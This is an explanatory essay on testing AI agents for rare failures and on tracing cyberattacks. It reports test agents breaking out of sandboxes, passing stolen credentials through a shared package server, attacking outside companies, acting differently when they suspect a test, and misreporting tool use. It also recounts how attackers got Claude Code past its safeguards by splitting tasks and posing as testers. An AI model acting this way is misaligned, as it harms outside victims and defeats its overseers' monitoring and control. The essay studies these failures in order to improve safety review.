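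Testers can observe a rare attack in far fewer runs if they start the agent in the situation that leads to it. Suppose that situation arises in one run in 10,000 and the agent then attacks 83% of the time. A tester sampling ordinary runs would need about 36,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing an attack, but only two if each run started from the dangerous situation. It is hard to know which situation to start from, and Anthropic knew because the attack had already happened.

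### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test can provide information about failures even if none occur during it. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's "elicitation probability" and estimates it by sampling many responses to the same query, or from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of a specific harmful answer.

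When a model handles a great many queries, much of the danger comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities, suggests that for large n these levels often follow a simple curve,

−ln Q(n) ≈ c / nᵏ

where c and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers.

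In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in a thousand. The values of −ln Q, where Q is the elicitation probability, are then 13.8 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in queries halves the figure. Two more halvings give 1.73 for 100,000 queries. The riskiest of those queries is therefore predicted to produce the behaviour 18% of the time, even though the worst query in the test would almost always have looked safe.

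In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it reassures the developer. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points, but picking one of two written options is very different from acting through a command line for six hours.

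Applying the method to agents would also take a lot of computing time. Measuring a one-in-a-thousand chance for a single starting point takes thousands of runs, and an agent's run can last hours. More fundamentally, the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same population, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that assumption fails.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, try to make test conversations match real use. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way to check how well the simulation predicted the new model's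 behaviour. OpenAI, where they work, says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has begun using the method in its safety reviews.

For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Estimates based on OpenAI's older collection of deliberately difficult prompts got it right in 7 of 13. But for the model GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the software that ran the simulation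 and the software that serves customers, which engineers could fix.

The method is still limited by the number of conversations it simulates. The researchers set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of cases, which is also the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. They concede that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

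Agents pose a further problem because their next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could also consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

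### The agent in the test and the agent in use

A test covers the harness as well as the model, so changing the harness can greatly change the result. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes later measurements of how often the company's models compromised systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that had led to the intrusion. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from OpenAI's commercial products instead of the plain prompts it uses to test research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "could fall" probably describes a favourable case. But even a much smaller effect would make tests with the plain prompts a poor guide to how the product behaves.

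A reviewer who tests only the bare model will overestimate the risk to ordinary customers. Testing only the finished product, however, reveals little about what the bare model might do inside the company. In July 2026, a bare research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the intrusion. The harm occurred during testing, and a review tied to release would not have covered the model. A better harness also makes the remaining risk harder to measure. If it cuts the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the number of clean runs needed to confirm the rate rises from 3,000 to 300,000.

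The finished product also changes. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI examined how leading developers oversee the AI agents that write the developers' own code. When a developer swaps in a new model, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until somebody updates them, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

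### Harder tasks and longer runs

The same agent in the same harness can become more dangerous when it works for longer. During the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to leave notes. Some of those budgets far exceeded those in its commercial products, because the company wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities.

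Task difficulty had an even clearer effect. No OpenAI model has solved any of 198 tasks in ExploitGym's set of 898, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Something similar happened at AISI when a model was given a task that had no solution because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems.

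A plausible explanation for the pattern is that an agent that finishes its task has no reason to look for another way in. A test suite full of solvable problems may therefore never put an agent into the state in which it does the most harm. Ordinary use will, because people ask for files that no longer exist and give agents expired passwords.

The number of runs is therefore a poor measure of exposure. A thousand clean ten-minute runs total about 167 hours of work, roughly the same as 21 eight-hour jobs. Even if the risk per hour were constant, a reviewer could not apply a bound of 0.3% per run to jobs that last a working day. OpenAI's findings suggest that the risk per hour may rise as a job continues without success, which would make short tests even more misleading.

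### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the things tested in most fields, a language model can react to a test, because the prompt often shows that it is a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its runs as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments built from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

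A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted, and may not act on the thought if it does. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, studied whether suspecting a test changes how models behave. They had trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying and withholding information, and the rate of such actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in one of them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test.

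The bias does not always make models look better in tests, so reviewers cannot treat test results as the optimistic case. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models heeded warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones. Their success depended on what they thought was being tested. When a model worked out that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. The rate was 23% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, presumably because a warning then looks like something to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately,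 and six models are a small sample, but the gap is large.

A model that has met thousands of simulated networks in testing may treat a real one as another simulation, and then behave worse than if it had never suspected a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Early in the run it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and carried on.

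Reviewers mostly detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. This works only if the model writes the suspicion down. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can tell. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models.

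More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and the simulated deployments show that they can work for conversations. For agents, the tests have to keep getting more realistic. OpenAI has found that more powerful models more readily detect inconsistent tool responses and made-up data, so an environment that was realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

### The comparison with medicine and aviation

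A reasonable reply is that reviewers of AI agents could accept a known rate of failure, as regulators of drugs and aircraft already do. Nobody can say how a particular patient will react to a new drug, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. Passengers board aircraft that have a small chance of crashing.

This correctly answers the claim that review is impossible, and the example of aspirin shows that good statistics can substitute for an explanation.

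Medicine gets good statistics by sampling, but it has better conditions for sampling than reviewers of agents do. Researchers can recruit patients who resemble the people who will take the drug. One patient's bad reaction does not cause the next patient's, whereas OpenAI's agents passed stolen passwords to one another, so a success in one run made others more likely. An approved drug remains the same chemical for decades, while developers replace their models every few months. Patients do respond to knowing they are in a trial, but researchers can hide from them whether they are receiving the drug, and reviewers have not yet found a reliable equivalent for agents.

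Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Aviation engineers instead calculate such rates from how often individual parts fail. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation depends on knowing how the parts fail and whether one failure can cause another. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to run deterministically.

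Nobody can yet break a language model down into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with aircraft. Tests of agents also lack the representative samples that medicine relies on. These gaps matter little when the consequences are small and reversible, such as a wrong answer from a shopping assistant. In those cases, a rough failure rate with monitoring after release is probably enough. When failures are rare and severe, testing agents is not comparable to testing aircraft or medicines.

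The engineering approach may suit the people and procedures around an agent better than the agent itself. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers borrowed three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants for identifying accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended. They applied these methods to a composite of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found problems with people and procedures. For example, the public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but none that can withdraw it.

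### Reviewing permissions instead of behaviour

A reviewer can limit an agent's access even when its behavior is unpredictable. If the agent has no password for the customer database and no network route to it, the reviewer need not estimate how often it would delete the data. The reviewer instead checks whether the agent can reach the database, a kind of check engineers have long experience with, and the result holds for every prompt and random seed.

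Anthropic overhauled its testing rules after its incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks outside testers to run agents by default in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no connection except to the model itself. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, check the isolation before every test, and have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet can turn out to be false. A monitor with authority to end the run should watch the agent as it works.

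Live monitoring is a change in practice. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their internal coding agents only after a session had ended, in OpenAI's case about 30 minutes later. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its cybersecurity tests that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs.

Staged release applies the same caution to the number of users, and the rule of three suggests a schedule for it. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, so another n runs should produce no more than about three failures on average. An operator could therefore start with 1,000 clean test runs, release the agent for another 1,000, and keep doubling the total as long as no failures occur. Ten doublings bring the total to about a million runs, with no more than about three failures expected at any stage.

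This works only if somebody notices the failures and three of them would be tolerable. It also requires early users to resemble later ones, which they often don't. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers that would use the model to find and fix security flaws. That was a sensible way to keep a dangerous tool away from attackers, but how professional defenders use the model is weak evidence of how the general public would use it.

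A review of an agent's permissions may not reveal everything the agent is able to do. OpenAI's test agents had permission to install software packages through Artifactory but not to use the internet. Artifactory contained a flaw that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's maker knew about, and the agents found it and used it to reach the internet. A careful reviewer could have read the list of permissions and seen nothing wrong. In Anthropic's case, somebody had left internet access open by mistake and no one had checked. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It later searched recent internal tests and found more configuration errors that its models had used, although none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

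A review of an agent's permissions depends on a test of its ability. How much an agent can do with access to a package service depends on how good it is at finding flaws in such services, and that changes with each new model. The remaining uncertainty is about the environment as well as the agent. This is some improvement, because people can inspect ordinary software line by line, repair a flaw permanently once they find it, and use agents to look for flaws before release.

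Several layers of protection help if they fail independently. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two independent barriers, it has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past both. This calculation does not apply to an agent that works methodically through one barrier and then the next, and a single mistake, such as using the same password for both, removes the advantage completely. Barriers also weaken over time. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that individually sensible exceptions to permissions accumulate, and that developers trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything.

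Some of what went wrong at OpenAI did not require exploiting a flaw. The company had given its agents a shared Artifactory password so they could install packages. The agents used it to write files there and read one another's files, creating the message board where they later exchanged stolen credentials.

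## How cyberattacks are attributed and which clues AI agents weaken

When an AI agent breaks into someone's systems, whether by accident or on an attacker's orders, the victim has to find out who is responsible. Investigators already traced attacks from machine to person to responsible party when all attackers were human. Lin explains this process with an invented case in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*.

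### From a machine to a responsible party

In Lin's example, an intruder breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is 84, but George has taken over her machine from a keyboard in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the group's leader had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who mentioned having problems with the San Francisco facility.

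To find the machine used in an attack, investigators start with the network address in the victim's logs. Public registries show which internet provider holds the address. A subpoena may then produce the subscriber's name, if the provider has kept its logs and does not share one address among many customers. With a search warrant, investigators can examine the subscriber's computer, where they may find malware that regularly contacts an address in another country, such as Greece. Each step needs new evidence and often new legal permission, which a foreign government may refuse.

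The address in Greece does not show who was typing, so investigators look for other evidence. In the example, the hackers who have used this malware before are mainly Chinese, and George asked about the facility's security on a private Chinese forum eight days before the attack. Neither clue is conclusive, but together they make him a likely suspect. The last step, deciding who is responsible, is partly political. One could make a case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and Lin thinks technical evidence cannot settle what makes a state responsible.

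The security company Mandiant worked through all three steps in 2013 for a group of hackers it called APT1. It traced much of the traffic to blocks of addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the intruders' remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It linked email addresses to individual online identities, though it was much less sure of the real names. The victims' industries matched those that China considered strategic, and a Chinese army unit in the same area, Unit 61398, had a mission and resources similar to APT1's. Mandiant had high confidence in the link to the unit, but conceded that another secret organisation of Chinese speakers nearby might have been doing the same work.

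### Habits, tools and language

Investigators often recognise a group by its methods, which security companies call "tactics, techniques and procedures", or TTPs. Groups tend to reuse these methods across operations because it saves effort. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a typical pattern in which intruders send a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff, then open remote connections to other computers and install particular malware.

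An agent that chooses its methods at run time weakens this clue. One operator's attacks may look less alike, since the same agent can take different steps on different runs. Attacks by different operators may also look more alike if they all use the same agent. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which examines whether agents can imitate known hacking groups, argues that the techniques of different attackers converge in the early stages of an intrusion when they work through the same agents. It also points out that if agents imitate a group faithfully, an attacker can frame that group by giving an agent little more than the group's profile. The evidence so far comes from simulated attackers, so it is unclear how far real groups' techniques have converged.

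Tools can be more distinctive than methods. Researchers concluded that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two programs shared modules that were not widely available. An agent that writes a new script for each victim leaves no such module to match, and one that uses free security software leaves traces that match many other attackers.

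The skill an attack required also used to narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet used four or five previously unknown software flaws, and its makers needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges and probably a set of their own for testing. Few governments could have managed that. As agents get better at finding flaws, a sophisticated break-in becomes weaker evidence of the operator's own expertise, though the centrifuges would still be hard to get.

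AI agents weaken language clues in a similar way. Analysts linked the Careto malware to Spanish speakers partly because its authors used Spanish slang in file names and an encryption key. If a model writes the code, the names and comments reflect the model's training and instructions more than the operator's native language. The operator's prompts may still contain slang, but the victim usually doesn't see them.

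Some of the best evidence comes from carelessness. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a request for technical help that included his real email address. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on the service that hid his network address before logging in to a chat. An agent has no old forum posts that could identify it, but its operator still has to open accounts and rent servers, and can make the same mistakes in the process.

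Agents do create one new kind of clue. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) proposes traps that help a defender identify the model and harness behind an attack. For example, a fake system might require a written change record before it releases a password. Models differ in how they word and organise such a record and in which details they include, so the text helps to narrow down the model. The method identifies the software but not its operator. It is most useful when only one company runs the model, because the victim then knows whom to ask for records.

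### Working hours, targets and motive

Investigators widely use the hours when attackers are active to support other evidence, though Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers whose attack servers had been active during business hours in Shanghai and switched off for lunch, nights and weekends. An AI agent can work through the night, so investigators may learn little about where its operator lives from the times in a victim's logs. The times when a person starts the agent or approves its next step are still useful if investigators can get them.

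Targets are a more reliable clue as long as a person picks them. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest commercial rivals, and military plans suggest an intelligence agency. One spying program discovered in 2014 searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which revealed much about its owners' interests. If an operator tells an agent to steal military plans and it does so, investigators can still see the operator's choice.

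This reasoning fails when the agent's goal differs from its operator's. Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with Anthropic's made-up test target. An investigator asking who stood to gain from that attack would have looked at the company's competitors, and perhaps at foreign governments, and found that some of them had a motive.

According to Lin, attribution normally begins once investigators have established that the harm was intentional rather than the result of a malfunction or mistake. An agent can blur this distinction by stealing passwords and covering its tracks, as a malicious intruder would, even when nobody wanted it to attack anyone. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each significant action back through the transcript to see whether the agent's reasoning cited a user's message. This is a sensible way to separate what an operator wanted from what an agent improvised,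 but it requires the transcript, which a victim rarely has.

### Addresses, accounts and payments

Other clues do not depend on the attacker's motive or on whether it would act the same way again. An agent needs a network connection to reach its victim. It logs in with somebody's credentials and sends stolen data to a server that somebody rented, bought or hijacked. If it runs on a commercial model, the provider bills every call to an account. Chocron and colleagues conclude that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because they use many of the same accounts and networks and produce much the same metadata.

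These clues can also mislead, because attackers route traffic through other people's machines, pay with stolen cards and use other people's accounts, as they did before agents existed. An agent can make the trail longer by breaking into extra machines, and investigators need logs from each one, which may no longer exist. But if the logs do exist, they show the connection regardless of how the agent decided to make it.

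The model's provider often has the most useful records because it can see the account, prompts and tool calls, including those from failed attacks. Once the matching proposed by Chocron and colleagues has identified the account, the provider can warn the operator, stop the agent and preserve evidence for a court. But the account may be stolen, so investigators may still have a name attached to a login and no proof of who used it, much as they did with George's computer in Greece.

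### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group it labelled GTG-1002 was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. Over ten days, it mapped the campaign, banned the accounts it found, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

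The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak of several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting what it found, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to steal.

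Most of the tools were free security programs that many people use. A victim who found traces of them would have had little reason to suspect one group over another, or to connect its own break-in with one at a chemical company abroad. Anthropic could recognise the attacks as a single campaign because it had records of the work passing through its service. Those records were incomplete, since they covered only the use of Claude, and the group appears to have handed its access to other teams once it had got in.

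Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, in a statement quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes the group more tentatively as a "likely China nexus" actor.

The published report explains how the attack worked but gives almost no evidence for who was behind it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave more evidence in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he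 could not disclose.

Agents should make working hours less useful as a clue, but working hours were still visible in this case, probably because people still had to start each attack and approve its main steps. An operation that did not need those approvals could have continued through the holiday.

Critics complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file hashes that other organisations can look for in their systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises the missing details. The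 news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no reply, according to a story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with whom it had agreements.

The critics have a point. Publishing indicators would not have proved that China was responsible, but it would have let other companies find related attacks and check part of the story. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an attribution more credible and also improves it, because other analysts can add to the evidence. Mandiant's report on APT1 gave outsiders far more to examine than Anthropic's did. For Anthropic's attribution, the public has a circumstantial argument and the word of the company that holds the records. This is a reason to be less confident than Anthropic's statements were, but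 it is not evidence that Anthropic was wrong.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build something in-house, and she suggested that the group wanted to be seen. That is possible, but the group may have wanted the best coding agent available and expected its cover story to work for longer.

Anthropic has continued to track attackers this way. A catalogue entry for its September 2026 report on misuse lists 37 labels like GTG-1002.

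### Models on the attacker's own machines

An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware has no customer account with a provider, and no outside company holds the prompts or can ban the attacker partway through. If GTG-1002 had worked this way, investigators would have had to start from around 30 separate victims, many of which may not have known they had been attacked.

Identifying the model does not help much either. The kind of trap *Say Shibboleth* proposes might show that an attacker used a particular downloadable model, but thousands of other people may have the same file, and the developer may not know who they are.

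The rest of the chain remains, because the attacker's machines still have to connect to the victim's and running a capable model takes expensive processors. Rid and Buchanan distinguish between infrastructure that attackers rent, own or hijack, and this distinction also applies to the processors. A company that rents out processors has customer and payment records, even if it never sees the prompts. Processors the attacker owns have a physical location, and hijacked ones belong to another victim, who may notice a higher electricity bill.

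If police reach the attacker's machine, they may find more evidence than they would on a human hacker's laptop. In the 2025 campaign, Claude automatically wrote files recording the services it had discovered, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that operators could resume the work later. A private agent may keep similar notes. But the attacker can delete them, and police have to find the machine first, which is harder without a provider's records.

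### Human attackers are unpredictable too

Investigators identify human hackers even though no one can predict which command a hacker will type next. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity has been attributed. Rid and Buchanan think that attackers reliably make mistakes and that investigators need only one to identify an intruder. An agent's unpredictability should therefore not make attribution impossible either.

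Investigators attribute a cyberattack by working backwards from what happened, so they don't need to have predicted what an AI agent would do. Agents make attribution difficult more because many attackers can share the same one than because their behavior is hard to predict.

In an invented case, 21 groups are equally likely suspects. One sequence of commands appears in 80% of one group's attacks and 2% of everyone else's. Finding that sequence multiplies the odds that this group is responsible by 80/2 = 40. The odds rise from 1:20 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

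Now suppose the group switches to an agent that varies more, and the sequence appears in only 40% of its attacks. The multiplier falls to 20 and the probability to 50%, so the clue is weaker but still useful. Suppose instead that the group still shows the sequence in 80% of its attacks, but half of the other suspects adopt the same agent and show it at the same rate. The average rate among the other suspects rises to 41%, the multiplier falls to just under 2, and the probability drops to 9%.

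In this example, sharing an agent weakens attribution far more than randomness does. A deterministic agent that everyone used would cause the same problem. Other figures would give different results, but a sequence that only one group uses will still identify that group, however irregular its behavior becomes.

The objection is also weaker than it looks because it relies on published cases, which are the ones investigators solved. Rid and Buchanan note that the most convincing public evidence in the cases they studied came from operators who made mistakes or didn't think about forensics. They expect a careful attacker to take longer to identify. An agent may help a careless attacker become more careful, though how often this happens is unknown.

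AI agents may make attribution harder when it depends on the attacker's habits, working hours or motive. They should make much less difference when investigators can trace addresses and accounts to the operator.

### When a state is responsible

Even if investigators know which machine and person carried out an attack, a government may still have to show that another state is legally responsible. The main rules on state responsibility are in articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept much of their content as customary law.

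A state is responsible if the conduct counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes to another state, unless it has a legal justification such as self-defence. Samuli Haataja sets out the tests in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Conduct counts as the state's own if it comes from:

- a state organ, such as the army or an intelligence agency;
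- a private body that the law has given governmental powers;
- people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control; or
- anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

A state cannot escape responsibility by showing that its officials disobeyed orders. In the *Caire* case, Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a French boarding-house owner and then killed him. Mexico was responsible because the men wore uniforms and used their barracks, and so appeared to act with official authority.

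Haataja applies the same reasoning to autonomous software, which he regards as a tool. If an intelligence officer launches an agent on official business and it spreads to a country nobody meant to attack, the state is responsible for that too. The legal test is whether the officer acted with state authority, not whether the agent's makers expected what it did. This seems right for state organs, because otherwise a government could reduce its responsibility by using less reliable agents.

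The test is harder to apply to contractors and volunteers. The International Court of Justice has required instructions for each operation in which a violation occurs, and lawyers disagree about how specific those instructions must be. James Crawford, a leading authority on the subject, thought that a state giving open-ended instructions may be responsible for acts incidental to the task. Suppose an intelligence service hires a company to copy documents from a foreign ministry, and the company's agent wipes a hospital server while looking for a way in. The state could reply that it had ordered only spying. If wiping the server was a step towards getting the documents, Crawford's approach would favour the hospital's government. If the agent was pursuing another goal, the link to the instructions would be much weaker. A court would need the agent's transcript to determine why it wiped the server.

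Intent can matter again when a court decides whether the state breached an obligation. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* explains that the ban on using force does not require intent. An agent that causes serious physical damage through a programming error can therefore put a state in breach. Violations of sovereignty do not require intent either, although states disagree about how much harm a remote operation must cause. The rule against intervention does require it, because the rule prohibits coercing another state over matters that state has the right to decide for itself, and coercion has to be deliberate.

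An agent sent to read an election office's emails might lock the electoral roll by mistake. The damage would look the same if a government had ordered it, but only a deliberate attempt to coerce would count as intervention. A government could admit the spying and blame the agent for locking the roll. To disprove this, the victim would need evidence of what the operators asked the agent to do, because the damage would no longer be reliable evidence of motive.

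Most states regard cyber espionage with little or no other effect as lawful under international law, though France and Iran appear to hold that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates their sovereignty. Even conclusive proof that China ran the 2025 campaign would therefore not settle whether China had broken international law.

A private company testing its own agents does not normally act for a state. If one of its agents attacks a foreign organisation, none of the four grounds for state responsibility is likely to apply unless the government gave instructions or later adopted the attack as its own. Lin ranks state involvement from banning hacking but being unable to stop it, through tolerating and encouraging it, to directing or conducting it. States have not agreed how much involvement makes a state responsible.

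Lin also considers a warship whose captain fires a missile without orders. He thinks the captain's government would have to show that the captain had acted on his own, for instance by releasing his orders and the ship's message traffic. A government whose AI agent had exceeded its orders could release the agent's prompts and transcript. Under the *Caire* rule, the government would still be responsible for an attack by its own forces, but the disclosure might persuade the victim not to retaliate. The disclosure would also expose the government's methods and perhaps its other targets, so many governments would probably prefer to say nothing.

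## How the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models were traced

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders without being told to, and each published an account. Readers can therefore compare what the victims saw with what the operators recorded.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. By 16 July, when it disclosed the attack, it had repaired the flaws that let the intruder in, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It also knew that the intruder had entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, gathered passwords and keys, and spread to several groups of internal machines. The intruder had worked from many short-lived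 sandboxes and relayed its instructions through public services.

Hugging Face knew much less about who was responsible. It thought the attacker had probably adapted a harness made for security research, which was close to the truth. It said the model might be a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a downloadable one that had none. Both guesses about the model were wrong, since the model mainly responsible was OpenAI's unreleased research prototype. Hugging Face's guesses fitted a deliberate attacker, which is what almost any investigator would have assumed.

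*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a fuller timeline that Hugging Face later released. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs on an outside machine that the attacker had hijacked. It retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them against its own. The attacker had encrypted much of what it sent. Commercial models refused to help with the analysis because the material contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, itself.

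The only customer content the intruder had opened was five datasets that seemed to come from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related set of hacking exercises. This was the one good clue to the motive, because a criminal with a company's production passwords would normally want something more valuable than test answers. It suggested that the intruder was running those exercises, but so were many laboratories and universities.

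### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had been getting warnings about its agents for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board on Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, an automated search for open network services. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test could continue.

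A week later, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. An alert on 5 July led responders to an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet appreciate that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered.

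The responders on 27 June correctly traced the port sweep to the machines that caused it and the test those machines were running. They did not foresee what the agents would do next. This unpredictability impaired the decision about whether the test was safe to continue, but not the tracing.

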